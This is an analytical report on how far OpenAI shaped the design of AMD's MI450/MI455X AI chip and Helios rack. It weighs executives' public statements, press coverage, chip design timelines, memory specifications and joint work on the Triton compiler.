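# OpenAI's input into the design of AMD's MI450 AI chip

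## Background: AMD, OpenAI and how a customer can influence a chip

The MI450 is a generation of AI chips from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chip designer that competes with Nvidia for AI companies' business. At an AMD event in San Jose, California, on 12 June 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a very early design partner for the chip. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked AMD for listening to OpenAI's input. In a press release that day, AMD (2025) described "deep design engagements" with OpenAI.

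The term "design partner" does not specify what OpenAI contributed, because it has no fixed legal or technical meaning and can cover anything from a wish list to joint engineering. OpenAI's influence also depends on when it gave its input, since a customer can change almost anything about a chip three years before it goes on sale but very little of the silicon one year before.

### What AI companies buy

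An accelerator is a processor built for the heavy arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators, including AMD's, descend from graphics processors and are still called GPUs. AMD and Nvidia make merchant accelerators, which any buyer can order, while Google and Amazon have custom chips designed for their own data centres. The distinction has become less clear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of chip shipments, treats Google's TPU as a custom chip but notes sales to outside customers such as Anthropic from 2026.

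OpenAI uses both routes. According to *OpenAI Strengthens Ties With AMD*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI plans to install custom chips designed with Broadcom, starting in the second half of 2026. Together with their supporting equipment, the chips would draw 10 gigawatts (10 billion watts). OpenAI can set the specification of a custom chip, but it is only one of several customers with a say in an AMD chip, since AMD has to sell the same product to others. According to AMD, Meta was also working with it on plans for the MI400 series in June 2025. A feature that suits OpenAI may suit Meta just as well, so it is hard for outsiders to credit either company with it.

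Buyers want different things from a chip depending on the work it will do. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while inference depends more on memory than training does, because the chip must keep fetching the model's stored numbers as it produces text. AMD weighted these factors differently for the two tasks when it projected the efficiency of future racks in a footnote to its June 2025 release. For training, it gave arithmetic speed a weight of 70%, memory bandwidth 10% and bandwidth between chips 20%. For inference, the weights were 45%, 32.5% and 22.5%.

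This memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Its speed limits how fast a model can generate text, and its size limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once. Each conversation needs its own KV cache, the data a language model keeps for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read or written. For example, a model with 80 layers might store eight "key" and eight "value" vectors per token in each layer, with 128 numbers in each vector and two bytes per number. Each token would then take up 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up about 33 gigabytes, in addition to the space the model itself needs. An AI lab has a better idea than any chipmaker of how long its users' conversations will run and how large its next models will be.

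By 2025 big customers were also comparing systems of linked chips rather than single chips. The largest models run across many chips, which must constantly swap data over a scale-up network, the fast links that let them work as one machine. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) pointed out in *AMD 2.0*, a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that AMD's chip for that year, the MI355X, could link only eight processors this way, while the Nvidia system buyers compared it with, the GB200 NVL72, linked 72. Patel and colleagues thought the MI355X could still compete on small and medium models, but not on the most demanding reasoning models.

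AMD responded by selling the MI450 generation as a complete server rack, called Helios. *AMD unveils big AI ambitions and glimpse into chip industry’s future* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company by then had more than 1,000 rack design engineers, according to its chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster. Customers buying a whole rack have more of the design to comment on, including power supply, cooling and networking.

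### AMD as the challenger

AMD was far behind Nvidia in AI chips before sales of the MI450 began. The research firm Futurum put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips at 85% in the fourth quarter of 2024, and AMD's at 6%. AMD's position was similar a year later, on a different measure. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts AMD's shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 at the equivalent of 226,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 2.96 million for Nvidia. AMD's share was about 5% of the total for the five companies in the ranking. The measure converts each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic into a number of H100s, and Epoch AI cautions that real performance can differ from such specifications.

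Software accounts for part of the gap. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so new techniques tend to reach AMD's equivalent, ROCm, months later. Switching may not be worth the trouble for a small team, but Albergotti argued that the biggest AI companies can justify it for even small efficiency gains. If so, AMD's best prospects were a handful of very large buyers, and AMD had more reason than Nvidia to build what one of those buyers asked for.

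### How a chip takes shape

A large processor takes roughly three to four years to go from first plans to volume sales. AMD's announcements do not include dates for the stages of the MI450's design, so the durations here are rough figures for chips of this size. The stages overlap in practice.

Work on a chip starts with setting requirements, which takes perhaps three to six months. The chipmaker decides what the chip is for and sets targets for price, power, memory and launch date. No circuits exist yet, so a customer can ask for nearly anything, including a different product.

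Over the next six to twelve months, architects turn the targets into a plan. They decide how many arithmetic units and stacks of HBM the chip will have, which number formats it will handle and how fast its links will run. They test the plan in software models that estimate how a given workload would perform. A lab can make those estimates much better by describing its workloads or providing samples. If its researchers expect to run models in 4-bit numbers or conversations to become ten times longer, this is when the chipmaker most needs to know.

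Engineers then write out the logic in detail and, in physical design, lay it out as billions of transistors and the wiring between them. This takes a year to eighteen months, sometimes longer, and ends with "tape-out", when the finished layout goes to the factory. A customer might still get a small feature added early in this work. Adding another stack of HBM near the end would require a new layout and a new package, and would probably delay the chip by many months. The rack is easier to change because its boards, cooling and cabling are designed later and can be revised faster.

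First silicon, the earliest working samples, arrives roughly four months or more after tape-out. Testing takes another six to twelve months, and a serious fault can mean sending a corrected layout back to the factory. Customers with early samples can report bugs and push for changes to clock speeds, power limits and firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip, but by this stage nobody can change the amount of arithmetic hardware on it.

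Software preparation begins on simulators before any silicon exists and continues for as long as customers use the chip. Outsiders can influence this software within months. SemiAnalysis published a harsh review of AMD's software in December 2024, and Su arranged a call with its engineers within hours. By April, Patel and colleagues wrote, AMD had added MI300 chips to the automated tests of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, where it previously had no MI300X. AMD (2026) wrote in a July account of the partnership that OpenAI had worked with the new-generation Helios systems for several months to get its software ready. Access to working racks comes after the main design decisions, so it is good evidence of joint software work but little evidence of who shaped the silicon.

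Volume production follows about a year after first silicon. The remaining questions are mostly commercial: how many chips, when, at what price and for which buildings. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that, on AMD's November 2026 earnings call, Su described planning 2027 sites and power supplies jointly with customers.

AMD began shipping the MI450 generation in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Counting back gives an estimate of the second half of 2025 for first silicon, and 2023 to early 2024 for most of the architecture work. This fits with Patel and colleagues already writing about the chip's architecture and rack versions in April 2025. It also fits with AMD's footnote to its performance projections of 5 June 2025, which based them on "the design of a future AMD Instinct MI400 Series GPU". AMD had therefore very probably made the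 main design choices by the time Su and Altman shared a stage, and any influence OpenAI had on those choices would have come a year or two earlier.

If a request comes too late for one chip, AMD can still include it in the next. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the press release for its July 2026 launch event, lists the MI500 series for 2027 and the MI600 for 2028. Since AMD releases a new generation every year and each takes three years or more to design, it must be working on several at once.

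### MI400, MI450, MI455X and Helios

AMD has not named these chips consistently. Its June 2025 press release referred to the "MI400 Series", while Su spoke of the MI450. In October, AMD and OpenAI signed an agreement for what OpenAI (2025) called "MI450 Series GPUs". At the launch in July 2026, AMD (2026) went back to MI400 Series as the family name and presented two main models: the MI455X for large AI installations and the MI430X for scientific computing and "sovereign" AI, meaning national projects. *AMD Q3 2026 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026) still used "MI450 Series" in November.

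MI450 and MI400 are two names for one generation. The MI455X is the model used in Helios racks, each of which holds 72 of them and 18 of AMD's "Venice" central processors. The MI430X is for customers who need high-precision arithmetic for scientific simulation, which is of little use for language models. So when AMD credits OpenAI with helping to shape the MI400 generation, it most plausibly means the MI455X and its rack.

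### OpenAI and AMD before June 2025

OpenAI began using AMD's chips through Microsoft. AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, and Microsoft installed it in its cloud service, Azure, where OpenAI rented computing power. AMD said that by June 2025 OpenAI was using the MI300X on Azure for research and to run GPT models for users, but it did not say how many chips this involved.

Some accounts trace OpenAI's influence back to the MI300X. *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI* (2025), from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, reports that OpenAI had worked with AMD for years, "providing inputs on the design" of older chips such as the MI300X. *OpenAI Strengthens Ties With AMD* turns this into the stronger claim that OpenAI "contributed to the design". Neither article describes any of these inputs. A chip that launched in December 2023 would normally have had its architecture settled by 2021 or early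 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before OpenAI was a large buyer, so input on software or late adjustments is more plausible.

The commercial relationship between AMD and OpenAI was less secure than it looked on stage. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Microsoft had been disappointed with AMD's chips early in 2024 and had placed no follow-on orders that year. They now saw renewed interest from OpenAI, through the cloud provider Oracle, and from a few other large customers, though still not from Microsoft. That interest depended on AMD offering "sweet-heart pricing". This was an analyst firm's reading of demand, and neither AMD nor OpenAI confirmed it. But Oracle did appear at the June event, with plans to offer clusters of up to 131,072 MI355X chips. The same month, Albergotti asked Papermaster whether MI400 chips could go into Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that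 OpenAI was building with Oracle. Papermaster answered "absolutely" and gave no details.

Two months before Su called OpenAI a very early design partner, the best-informed outside account described OpenAI as haggling over price. It could have been doing both, since a lab that is deciding whether to buy has good reason to tell the seller what it needs, and the seller has good reason to listen.

### Timeline

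- December 2023: AMD launches the MI300X, the chip with which the two companies date the start of their collaboration.
- 12 June 2025: Su and Altman appear together at AMD's event in San Jose, where AMD previews Helios.
- 6 October 2025: OpenAI agrees to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several generations, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450 in the second half of 2026, and receives a warrant to buy AMD shares.
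- 23 July 2026: AMD launches the MI400 series and Helios. OpenAI expects to bring its first racks online from the fourth quarter.
- Third quarter of 2026: AMD starts shipping the MI455X in volume. On 3 November, Kovar reported, Su named OpenAI among the customers whose first Helios racks were already running, alongside Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

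## What AMD and OpenAI said about the input

### The exchange on stage in June 2025

The two companies first described OpenAI's role at the June 2025 keynote, according to AMD's official transcript. Su raised it near the end, after presenting the MI400 series and Helios. Su said AMD had spent the past few years asking customers what they would need, and that one of them, OpenAI, had been "a very, very early design partner". OpenAI had given "significant feedback on the requirements for next generation training and inference", Su said.

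The word "requirements" is informative because a customer has the most influence while AMD is still setting them. But requirements define what a chip must be able to do, and the chipmaker works out how. Su's wording is consistent with OpenAI explaining its workloads and plans, but does not suggest that OpenAI's engineers designed any part of the chip.

Once Altman was on stage, Su used a stronger phrase, "the deep design on MI450", and added that OpenAI had been early with "some of the important insights". She then asked how that work had evolved. Altman replied, without describing the insights, that OpenAI was already running some work on the MI300X, that AMD had been working on the MI450 for a couple of years, and that OpenAI was "very grateful for you listening to our input".

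This shows that OpenAI gave input and thought AMD had paid attention. It doesn't show whether AMD changed anything, since AMD may have already planned to build what OpenAI requested. It is also unclear when OpenAI gave its advice. A couple of years before June 2025 is mid-2023, when AMD was probably working on the chip's architecture, but Altman was referring to AMD's work, not OpenAI's advice. Altman also hoped the input would represent what "the industry as a whole needs", acknowledging that AMD would sell the chip to OpenAI's rivals.

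Su described the only actual request in the conversation. She recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's engineers asked AMD for "lots and lots of flexibility because things change so much". Neither speaker explained what that meant in hardware. It could mean arithmetic units that handle several number formats, so that a lab can move from 8-bit to 4-bit models without buying new chips, fewer circuits built for one particular algorithm, or spare memory in case conversations get longer. These options compete for space, power and money, so an architect could not choose between them from the request alone. Other big buyers want flexibility too. Meta's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, brought it up at AMD's keynote the following year, according to the transcript, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026).

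Altman also praised the chip's memory architecture as "great for inference" and thought it could be an "incredible option for training as well". He had just explained that OpenAI needed "tons of memory", along with more processors of every kind, because reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. But a few minutes earlier Su had called memory AMD's "sweet spot" and said, "We've always had this memory architecture." If so, AMD would probably have built a chip with a lot of memory anyway, and OpenAI's needs supported that choice.

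In his most quoted remark, Altman recalled his reaction when Su first described the specifications AMD had in mind: "there's no way. That just sounds totally crazy. That's too big." Taken literally, this suggests that AMD, rather than OpenAI, came up with the ambitious numbers, since Altman would probably not have been so surprised by specifications OpenAI had demanded.

This reading has limits. Altman was describing a conversation between two chief executives, and OpenAI's engineers may have talked to AMD's beforehand, so AMD's proposal could already have reflected what OpenAI's engineers wanted. He was also complimenting AMD in front of its customers. Still, the two speakers described only two moments from the design process, a general request from OpenAI and a specific proposal from AMD. Neither named a feature that AMD had added, dropped or resized because of OpenAI.

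### How the press reported it

Some news reports described a closer connection between OpenAI and the chip than Altman had claimed. BNN Bloomberg's *AMD unveils AI server as OpenAI taps its newest chips* (2025), a Reuters story, reported Altman as saying that OpenAI "is using AMD's MI300X and MI450 chips". Altman had said this only of the MI300X. OpenAI could not have been using the MI450 for its work in June 2025. On an investor call the following February, AMD (2026) said the chip was still in validation and samples would go to customers shortly. OpenAI received its first Helios racks around April 2026, judging by a statement in July that it had had them for three months.

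In another version of the story, *AMD unveils AI server as OpenAI taps its newest chips*, Cherney and Nellis (2025) did not make this claim. They wrote that OpenAI was working with AMD on the MI450 chips "to improve their design for AI work". That is closer to the transcript, although the present tense implies that the design was still open. Both versions began by reporting that Altman had said OpenAI would adopt AMD's latest chips. Altman said he was "extremely excited for the MI450" but did not promise to buy any, and the purchase agreement came four months later.

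One account also left out Altman's uncertainty about using the chip for training. Fierce Electronics' *OpenAI's Altman excited about AMD's 'totally crazy' MI400X specs* merged two sentences, so that he seemed to call the memory great for inference "[and] for training as well". In the transcript, he thought only that the chip could be a good option for training. CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450* (2025) kept the distinction and otherwise quoted the exchange almost word for word.

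Some accounts attribute the claim about OpenAI's input into the older MI300X to Reuters. RTÉ's October 2025 report, which also quotes a Reuters interview with an AMD executive, gives no source for the claim. The companies described their work differently. In their joint announcement that month, OpenAI and AMD dated their "hardware and software collaboration" from the MI300X. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of infrastructure, said at the July 2026 keynote that the partnership "got started on MI300", then talked about optimising software and networking and running OpenAI's models, all of which is work on a finished chip. A reporter could easily have shortened "collaboration since the MI300X" to "input on the design of the MI300X", though Reuters may have had a source it did not mention.

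### Later accounts

In their October 2025 announcement, OpenAI and AMD mostly described future work. They wrote that they were "sharing technical expertise to optimize their product roadmaps", so each company was to advise the other on its plans. They did not credit OpenAI with shaping the MI450. On AMD's earnings call a month later, Su promised that the two would work "even more closely" on future hardware, software, networking and whole systems (AMD, 2025).

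Su and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed the agreement in a joint television interview, which is transcribed on Dailymotion. Asked whether AMD's technology had a clear advantage over Nvidia's for inference, Brockman replied that different balances of memory and computing power suit different jobs, so OpenAI gained from having a variety of chips. Su called OpenAI "the ultimate power user of our chips" and said it tested AMD "in very good ways". In these remarks, neither gave details of OpenAI's design input, and Su's description fits a demanding customer more than a designer.

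Brockman also said that getting training to work on a new kind of chip takes a huge effort, and that OpenAI had "really only done the work for NVIDIA". His statement is more believable because it didn't reflect well on AMD. Yet Su had said in June that OpenAI's feedback covered both training and inference. OpenAI could tell AMD what its training runs required, but it would have been drawing mainly on experience with Nvidia's hardware. For inference, it was using AMD chips and could tell AMD where they fell short.

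In January 2026 Su gave OpenAI more credit. In her keynote at CES, the Las Vegas technology show, she told Brockman that "a lot of" the MI455 and Helios had come through feedback between the two engineering teams, according to Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026* (2026). She then asked what OpenAI's customers wanted and how OpenAI would use the chip. Brockman again talked about the balance of resources on a GPU, this time with a slide comparing AMD's generations. ChatGPT had made the slide from AMD's own materials, so it does not show what OpenAI had asked for.

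Brockman then described two kinds of demand that call for different chip designs. A chip needs low latency (a short delay) when a person is waiting for an answer, and high throughput (as much total output as possible) when AI agents are working in the background. Chips raise throughput by handling many requests in one batch, because each number they fetch from memory is then used for more users. But larger batches make each user wait longer for the next word and fill more of the memory with KV caches. Background work therefore favours large memory and high arithmetic capacity, while live conversations favour fast memory and fast links between chips.

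This was the most technical of OpenAI's public remarks about what it needed from AMD, but Brockman was describing pressures on "hardware manufacturers such as yourself" and did not connect them to any decision about the MI455X. He also wanted hardware "really tuned to our applications". That is hard to reconcile with the engineers' earlier request for flexibility, since tuning a chip for one kind of work usually makes it worse at others. OpenAI's needs may have changed as its products became more settled, or its engineers may have wanted both some tuning and some flexibility.

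OpenAI's most direct account came in July 2026, when AMD launched the chip. Katti told the keynote audience that OpenAI gives AMD insight into its models and future workloads, and that AMD's team quickly turns this into "better chips, better systems, better software". Katti said this had "worked really well with MI400". The collaboration had also "left shifted" much of OpenAI's engineering work, Katti said, meaning that its engineers could do the work earlier and get the new machines running sooner. This helps a company short of computing power, but it does not require any change to the chip.

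In its own account of the event, AMD describes the same exchange as a "feedback loop" that "helped shape" the MI400 generation and is continuing with the MI500. In the summary at the top of the page, AMD omits "helped" and credits the loop with shaping the chips. AMD also described the partnership as "evolving from product collaboration to full-stack co-design", meaning joint design of everything from the silicon to the software and the models. Katti, too, spoke of co-design mainly as future work, covering processors, memory, networking, storage, power and cooling across a whole data centre.

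So both companies expected to work more closely on later chips than they had on the MI450. That closer work may take longer to come about than the mention of the MI500 implies, because Su had said in June 2025, four months before the companies signed their agreement, that AMD was already "deep into development" of the MI500 and its rack. If AMD's later chips take about as long to design as the MI450, the MI600, due in 2028, would be the first with most of its architecture still open when the companies signed.

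### How reliable the statements are

AMD had good reason to emphasize OpenAI's part in the design, because a chip OpenAI helped design is easier to sell to buyers who follow its lead than one it only bought. RTÉ reported that when AMD and OpenAI announced their agreement in October, AMD's strategy chief, Mat Hein, predicted that other buyers would follow OpenAI because of its influence. CRN Asia called Altman's endorsement a major boost, because Nvidia owed much of its recent wealth to OpenAI, which had built ChatGPT on Nvidia's chips.

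Altman's praise for AMD's next chip also benefited OpenAI by strengthening its bargaining position with Nvidia. Jack Gold, an analyst at J. Gold Associates, told Fierce Electronics that customers with a single supplier have "virtually no leverage in negotiations", and that a credible AMD would give them some back. From October 2025, OpenAI also had a warrant for AMD shares, which gave it a direct interest in AMD's success. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), a report on the July launch, warned about this kind of circular financing and noted that the performance comparisons at the launch were AMD's own.

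Su, Altman, Brockman and Katti have given compatible accounts for more than a year. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI had input into the design, because partners with a shared interest would be expected to agree. The modesty of OpenAI's claims is better evidence, since people inventing a design role would probably have made it more impressive. OpenAI's three executives each had a large audience and a friendly question from Su, but they claimed only to have offered input or insight, or talked about what OpenAI needed.

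Su also evidently did not use "design partner" as a courtesy title for every large customer. At the July 2026 keynote, she introduced Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as AMD's newest partner for these chips. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown recalled that a single engineer had set Claude to work on an older AMD rack and left it running over a weekend. Neither Su nor Brown suggested that Anthropic had influenced the MI450's design, although that claim would have been just as useful for marketing.

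The lack of detail could be due to secrecy. Competitors could have learned about both AMD's chip and OpenAI's plans for its models from a list of what OpenAI asked for in 2023. This explanation was weaker in July 2026 than in June 2025, because AMD had by then published the chip's main specifications and could have credited OpenAI with one of them without revealing much more. Alternatively, OpenAI's advice may have been general, and AMD may have combined it with similar advice from other customers, leaving no single feature to credit to OpenAI.

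Gold's view of the June exchange makes this second possibility more likely. Gold told Fierce Electronics that it is not unusual for a big-name GPU user to give such input, since the chipmaker learns what the problems are and the customer gets a product better suited to its needs. AMD's dealings with Meta support this. On the February 2026 call, AMD described Meta as "also an early definition customer" for the MI450. Su said AMD had developed the Helios rack with Meta, on an open standard for extra-wide racks. Su has said nothing as concrete in public about OpenAI's influence on the hardware.

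## What the finished hardware and software show

The MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, is well suited to the needs Altman had described a year earlier. He had said OpenAI needed a lot of memory and more processors of every kind to run reasoning models. But AMD could have built a suitable chip without OpenAI's advice, so its other reasons for the design choices matter too.

### How the product matches OpenAI's needs

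According to AMD, each MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. They hold 432 GB, compared with 288 GB for both AMD's previous chip and Nvidia's competing chip, Rubin. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) point out in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a SemiAnalysis report on the launch, that the gap in memory speed is much smaller. AMD announced a speed of 19.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) in June 2025 and launched the chip at 23.3 TB/s.

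| | AMD MI355X | AMD MI455X | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Chips in one scale-up network | 8 | 72 | 72 |

AMD had to choose the number of memory stacks early because it affects the shape of the silicon. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, the MI455X has two large base dies, each carrying four compute dies and connecting to six memory stacks. Shan and colleagues noted that the side of each base die facing the memory is 32 mm long, and that the MI300X's 29 mm was too short for three stacks. If OpenAI influenced the number of stacks, it was probably during the architecture work of 2023 and early 2024.

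Bandwidth is easier to raise late in a chip's development. It depends on the number of memory stacks, the number of data connections to each stack (2,048) and the speed of each connection. With 12 stacks, 19.6 TB/s requires about 6.4 gigabits per second on each connection, and 23.3 TB/s requires about 7.6. AMD could therefore reach the higher figure by using faster memory, without adding stacks.

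Helios also fits Altman's request for more processors of every kind. According to AMD, the rack's 18 central processors have up to 256 cores each, or up to 4,608 in all, and up to 36 TB of ordinary memory in addition to the 31 TB of HBM. AI agents need central processors to run code and use other software tools. A dedicated link lets a central processor read the GPUs' memory directly, at up to 256 GB per second counting both directions. But AMD sells central processors and had its own reasons to put them in the rack.

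### What the extra memory is worth

A rough calculation shows why a lab running long reasoning tasks would want a 432 GB chip. Take the illustrative model used earlier to explain the KV cache, with 80 layers and, in each layer, eight key and eight value vectors of 128 numbers per token. This time, store each number in one byte instead of two. The cache takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes per token,

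where the 2 stands for keys and values. A run of 100,000 tokens needs 16.4 GB.

Suppose the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up another 70 GB. A 288 GB chip then has 218 GB left, enough for 13 such runs at once, while a 432 GB chip has 362 GB left, enough for 22. The larger chip has 50% more memory but can hold 69% more runs, because the weights take up the same space on both.

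The gain in total output is smaller. To generate one more token for every run, a chip has to read the weights once, plus every run's cache. Rubin would read 283 GB for its 13 runs, taking about 12.9 milliseconds at 22 TB/s and producing about 1,010 tokens per second in total. The MI455X would read 430 GB for its 22 runs, taking 18.5 milliseconds and producing about 1,190 tokens per second, 18% more. Each run would be slower on the MI455X, at 54 tokens per second compared with 78 on Rubin. The MI455X's lead in total output in this example depends on AMD's late increase in bandwidth. At the 19.6 TB/s AMD first announced, its total would have been about 1,000 tokens per second, slightly below Rubin's.

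The example assumes that every run has reached its full length, that memory runs at its peak speed and that arithmetic never causes delays. It ignores the working space that software needs, and it doesn't account for the fact that large models usually run across many chips or that operators can move idle caches to cheaper memory. The cache may also be much smaller than in the example, which has eight heads. Shan and colleagues wrote that many of the newest large models compress the cache to the equivalent of one or two. OpenAI does not publish the design of its main models, so the benefit to OpenAI could be larger or smaller than the example suggests.

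### Other reasons for the same design

AMD was competing with Nvidia on memory well before the MI450. The MI355X had 288 GB, compared with 180 GB in Nvidia's B200. In *AMD Advancing AI*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) called this lead critical for inference on a single server, but noted that Nvidia's newer B300 also had 288 GB. AMD therefore had good reason to restore its lead even without input from OpenAI.

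Chen and colleagues wrote that Meta and xAI, as well as OpenAI, wanted AMD to get better at running a model across 16 or more GPUs. A scale-up network of 72 chips helps with this. AMD credits dozens of improvements inside the chip to "customer experience and feedback" from four earlier generations, but doesn't name any customer.

The final product also differs from what OpenAI reportedly wanted in at least two ways. Chen and colleagues criticised AMD for putting engineering effort into splitting one GPU into as many as eight smaller ones, a feature they said OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not asking for. The MI455X can still be split this way, which may suit cloud companies that rent out parts of a GPU. AMD's earlier plans also included up to 1 TB of slower memory attached to each chip, which could have held idle KV caches. The finished product lacks this memory, and Shan and colleagues blamed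 tight supply.

Much of the rest of the design resembles Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues found that AMD had cut the basic group of threads its chip runs together from 64 to 32, the number Nvidia uses, and had simplified its caches to work more like Nvidia's. AMD also added the Tensor Data Mover, which copies blocks of data from HBM into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Shan and colleagues called this unit almost identical to one in Nvidia's chips.

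These similarities do not rule out OpenAI's influence. OpenAI had written much of its software for Nvidia chips, so its engineers could reasonably have asked AMD for hardware that would run similar code well. But nearly every other AI developer had done the same, and AMD could see Nvidia's published designs.

OpenAI's request for flexibility, which Su recalled on stage, is the only request the companies have described. The chip's input/output system may reflect it. The MI455X has two identical input/output dies with 72 lanes each, and AMD can configure the lanes for several protocols, including those that connect GPUs to one another, to central processors and to network cards. Chen and colleagues explained this choice without mentioning OpenAI. They said AMD supported as many standards as it could because it had learned from the weak links on the MI300X, lacked the engineers to build an equivalent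 of Nvidia's switch and did not want to shut out other suppliers.

This flexibility may have increased the need for retimers, chips that clean up and resend signals weakened by the rack's copper cables. Shan and colleagues reported that up to 85% of the links need them. A rack needs more than 550, which adds cost and power use. The analysts were unsure whether the flexible lanes or weaker circuits were the reason so many retimers are needed.

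Number formats better fit Su's explanation that "things change so much". A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so chips give each block of numbers a shared scale factor to cover a wider range. The MI355X supported one 4-bit format, with 32 numbers per block. The MI455X also handles blocks of 16, which are usually more accurate because fewer numbers share a scale. Supporting both helps a lab that is unsure which format its next model will use. However, the smaller block comes from NVFP4, a format Nvidia introduced. Shan and colleagues wrote that NVFP4 was quickly becoming the default for 4-bit models, so AMD would have needed to support it regardless of OpenAI's input.

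### From 64 or 128 chips to 72

The rack design appears to have changed while OpenAI and AMD were talking. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues expected two versions of the MI450 rack, IF64 and IF128, which would link 64 and 128 chips. Seven weeks later AMD presented Helios, a rack that links 72. The earlier numbers were analysts' estimates, so AMD may have settled on 72 before April.

Neither company has publicly connected this number to OpenAI. Chen and colleagues named Meta instead, calling it "a key impetus behind the 72 GPU rack". That fits Su's later statement that AMD developed Helios with Meta, and AMD's account that the rack standard was developed in partnership with Meta.

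Nvidia's racks also link 72 chips, and AMD's choice of switch makes it more likely that this influenced AMD's number. Helios uses Broadcom switches with 512 lanes each, which would divide evenly among 64 or 128 chips but not among 72, so AMD uses 432 lanes on each switch and leaves 80 idle. An engineer considering only the switch would probably have chosen a different number of chips. Matching Nvidia's rack made the two products easier for buyers to compare.

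### Meta's version of the chip

Meta's influence is visible in the chip hardware. Shan and colleagues reported that most of Meta's orders are for a smaller version of the MI455X, with four compute dies instead of eight and six memory stacks instead of 12. Each stack has eight layers of memory rather than 12. If each layer holds as much as in the standard chip, Meta's version has 144 GB of memory, a third of the standard chip's.

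Meta's infrastructure teams chose this version for recommendation systems, which select what people see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Halving the GPU gives each one a larger share of the central processors' capacity. Nvidia had already made Meta a version of its GB200 rack with a similar balance. Because AMD assembles the MI455X from separate dies, it can offer a smaller version without redesigning every part.

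Shan and colleagues called the smaller chip "terrible for LLM training & inferencing". They predicted that it would badly hurt AMD's sales to Meta because TBD Lab, which develops Meta's most advanced language models, would prefer Nvidia's Rubin. Meta's recommendation teams had chosen the smaller chip before TBD Lab existed. The analysts urged AMD to persuade the lab to take the standard chip, which they expected to compete well with Rubin. They quoted no reply from Meta or AMD, but wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had begun exploring changes to Meta's infrastructure strategy after their earlier criticism.

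The criticism is about language models, and the chip may still be good at the job Meta chose it for. But the episode shows how quickly a large customer's advice can go out of date. A lab that asked for a specification in 2023 would have faced the same risk, which may be why OpenAI's engineers asked for flexibility.

No comparable OpenAI version of the MI455X has become public. OpenAI may have been happy with the standard chip because AMD had already taken its advice or because AMD's own plan happened to suit OpenAI, and the finished hardware would look the same either way.

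### Nvidia's response

AMD's memory plans also appear to have changed Nvidia's chip. According to Shan and colleagues, in 2025 Nvidia raised its target for Rubin's memory speed to make up for its disadvantage against the MI455X. Rubin has two-thirds as many stacks, so each connection has to run about 40% faster, at 10.7 gigabits per second against AMD's 7.6. Rubin's target was well above the original industry standard for HBM4, and memory makers had to rework their products. This delayed Rubin, though the analysts said the problems had been solved by July 2026.

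This explanation of Nvidia's motives comes from an analyst firm, and Nvidia had other reasons to want faster memory. The bandwidth figures support part of the explanation. At AMD's speed per connection, Rubin's eight stacks would have provided about 15.6 TB/s, less than the 19.6 TB/s that AMD had announced.

If the explanation is right, a customer that pushes one chipmaker for more memory can end up with a better chip from that chipmaker's rival too. OpenAI uses Nvidia's chips far more than AMD's, so it could have gained a lot this way. Nvidia's other customers, including OpenAI's competitors, would have gained too.

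### Triton and Gluon

Software gives better evidence of joint work because much of the code is public. A GPU runs a model through kernels, small programs that each perform an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Developers have usually written the fastest kernels with Nvidia's CUDA tools. Triton, a programming language that OpenAI maintains, lets them write kernels in a form of Python and describe operations on whole blocks of data. Its compiler divides the work among the GPU's threads and produces instructions for each chip. A lab that writes its kernels in Triton can move them between Nvidia and AMD with much less rewriting, although it may still have to tune them.

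Triton gained AMD support in stages. A copy of its public readme from the time of version 2.0 lists AMD GPUs as "under development". AMD was already working on support itself, and its ROCm 5.6 announcement, reposted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance as *New ROCm 5.6 Release Brings Enhancements and Optimizations*, mentions support for Triton. When AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, OpenAI said it would support AMD's AI accelerators in Triton 3.0 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). AIwire (2023) described this as "out-of-the-box support".

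Triton's readme listed AMD GPUs as supported hardware by December 2024. Chen and colleagues also dated working support to 2024, so that year is the best date for the first official support. The two companies were therefore preparing this software at about the time AMD was planning the MI450's architecture. Compiler engineers learn which chip features slow their code down, so this work would have been a natural way for OpenAI's advice to reach AMD's architects, though the public code does not show whether it did.

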